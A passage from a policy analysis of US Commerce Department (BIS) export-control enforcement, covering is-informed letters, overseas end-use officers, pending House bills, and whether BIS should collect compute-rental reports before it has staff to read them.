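Another provision could slow BIS's quickest response to a worrying report, the "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license. Licenses required by these letters would have to go through the normal interagency process. Cramer's office says any letter would expire after 60 days unless BIS publishes the restriction. But in the House text, the 60 days start when BIS issues a license under the letter, so a letter that never led to a license might not expire.

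Some limit makes sense because these letters can impose broad restrictions on one company without a public rule. IAPS describes one that required the AI developer Anthropic to get a license to export two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. But publishing the letters would warn a suspicious data center's other suppliers and customers, and BIS might prefer to keep an investigation quiet for longer than 60 days.

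Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove's amendment to the defense bill deals with a later step, end-use checks. It would require at least 30 export control officers abroad for five years, compared with the 11 it lists for 2025, and create a director to oversee hiring and decide with the State Department where to send the officers. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved her separate bill on the subject, H.R. 4505, by 41 to 3 on April 22, according to the bill tracker LegiList (*Export Controls Enforcement Act*, 2025).

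The amendment's minimum of 30 is the number Kessler said in June 2025 that he wanted, but by his count a year later, it may require only a few more people than BIS has. Its main value would be to protect those posts from cuts for five years, though it provides no money for them.

In her office's *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage*, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove justifies posting officers abroad partly by saying that the bureau's licensing workload has doubled since 2010. That is a better argument for licensing officers. The stronger case for posts abroad is that someone has to visit the data centers, and her amendment notes that dozens of countries have no assigned officer.

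*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. It is unclear whether either version includes the BIS amendments. The amendments will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless they become law in that bill or on their own.

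Other House bills concern the steps before and after a report. On April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) voted 44 to 0 for a bill to speed up decisions on Entity List proposals. It might help with a listing stuck between agencies, but probably not with one that senior officials are holding back to protect relations with China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog in Export License* says the two congressmen's licensing bill would also require the head of GAO to audit the review process.

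The newest proposals come from experts at CSIS and the University of Georgia. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published on November 9, proposes four steps to keep compliance manageable for companies while Commerce concentrates on enforcement and engages less with industry. These recommendations have no legal force. They address the burden on companies, but they could also reduce the bureau's workload, because a company that can get a clear answer about a form is less likely to file it wrongly or send a useless report to be safe.

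### Should reporting wait until BIS is ready?

One side would delay new reporting duties until BIS can use the reports. Early collection costs companies money, creates secrets to protect, and may lead customers to conclude that nobody checks the reports. The other side expects reports to be useful immediately because they deter violations, leave a record for later cases, and show Congress why the bureau needs staff.

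CISA's experience is a reason not to simply wait, since years of delay left the agency with unfinished systems and fewer staff. A delay gives an agency time to prepare, but it does not supply people or money, and it reduces the pressure to find them. BIS could wait years for spare capacity while Chinese companies trained several generations of models on rented chips.

The case that reporting duties deter forbidden customers is fairly strong at first. A provider that must report its large customers has to find out who they are, and some forbidden customers will leave rather than identify themselves. But a duty to keep records has much of the same effect, and the extra deterrence from sending those records to the bureau lasts only if someone acts on them.

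Experience with bank reports shows that stored reports help investigators who already have a suspect. Companies can store most of that material themselves if the law makes them keep it long enough. A government copy is better when an agent needs to search many providers' records quickly, when a provider might destroy evidence, or when asking the provider would tip off the customer. Those advantages are greatest for large clusters, which produce few reports. They hardly justify collecting thousands of small-rental reports that nobody plans to read.

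The idea that a backlog of reports will persuade Congress to pay for more staff has the weakest support. In the decade to 2023, license applications grew much faster than the licensing staff, and Congress added money mainly when its members were worried about Russia or China. Even when exporters complained to their representatives about long waits, the result was bills for audits and deadlines rather than more licensing staff. Exporters would have no such reason to complain about unread compute reports, although a yearly count of reports received, read and acted on would at least show Congress the problem.

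Holding unread reports also exposes an agency to blame. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission's inspector general found that the commission had received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud since 1992 but had never investigated it properly. Congress created the whistleblower program the next year, and the commission's budget grew, though the financial crisis was also a reason for both. An agency can therefore gain money and new powers after being blamed, but in this case that happened only after investors had lost billions.

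BIS can be blamed even if it has collected no compute reports. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes a December 2024 Senate staff report that criticized BIS's enforcement against Russia. Three months after that report, the administration withheld part of BIS's budget.

Fear of blame may still influence which duties officials choose. If a Chinese military laboratory trained a model on rented chips, officials would find it easier to tell a hearing that they had no report than to admit they had one and did not open it. Officials who expect such a hearing may prefer to collect no reports, or may escalate every doubtful one and give agents more cases than they can handle. BIS could assign each of 160 quarterly reports from a provider to a named analyst and record the analyst's decision. To do the same with 20,000, it would have to hire many more people or let software make most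 of the decisions.
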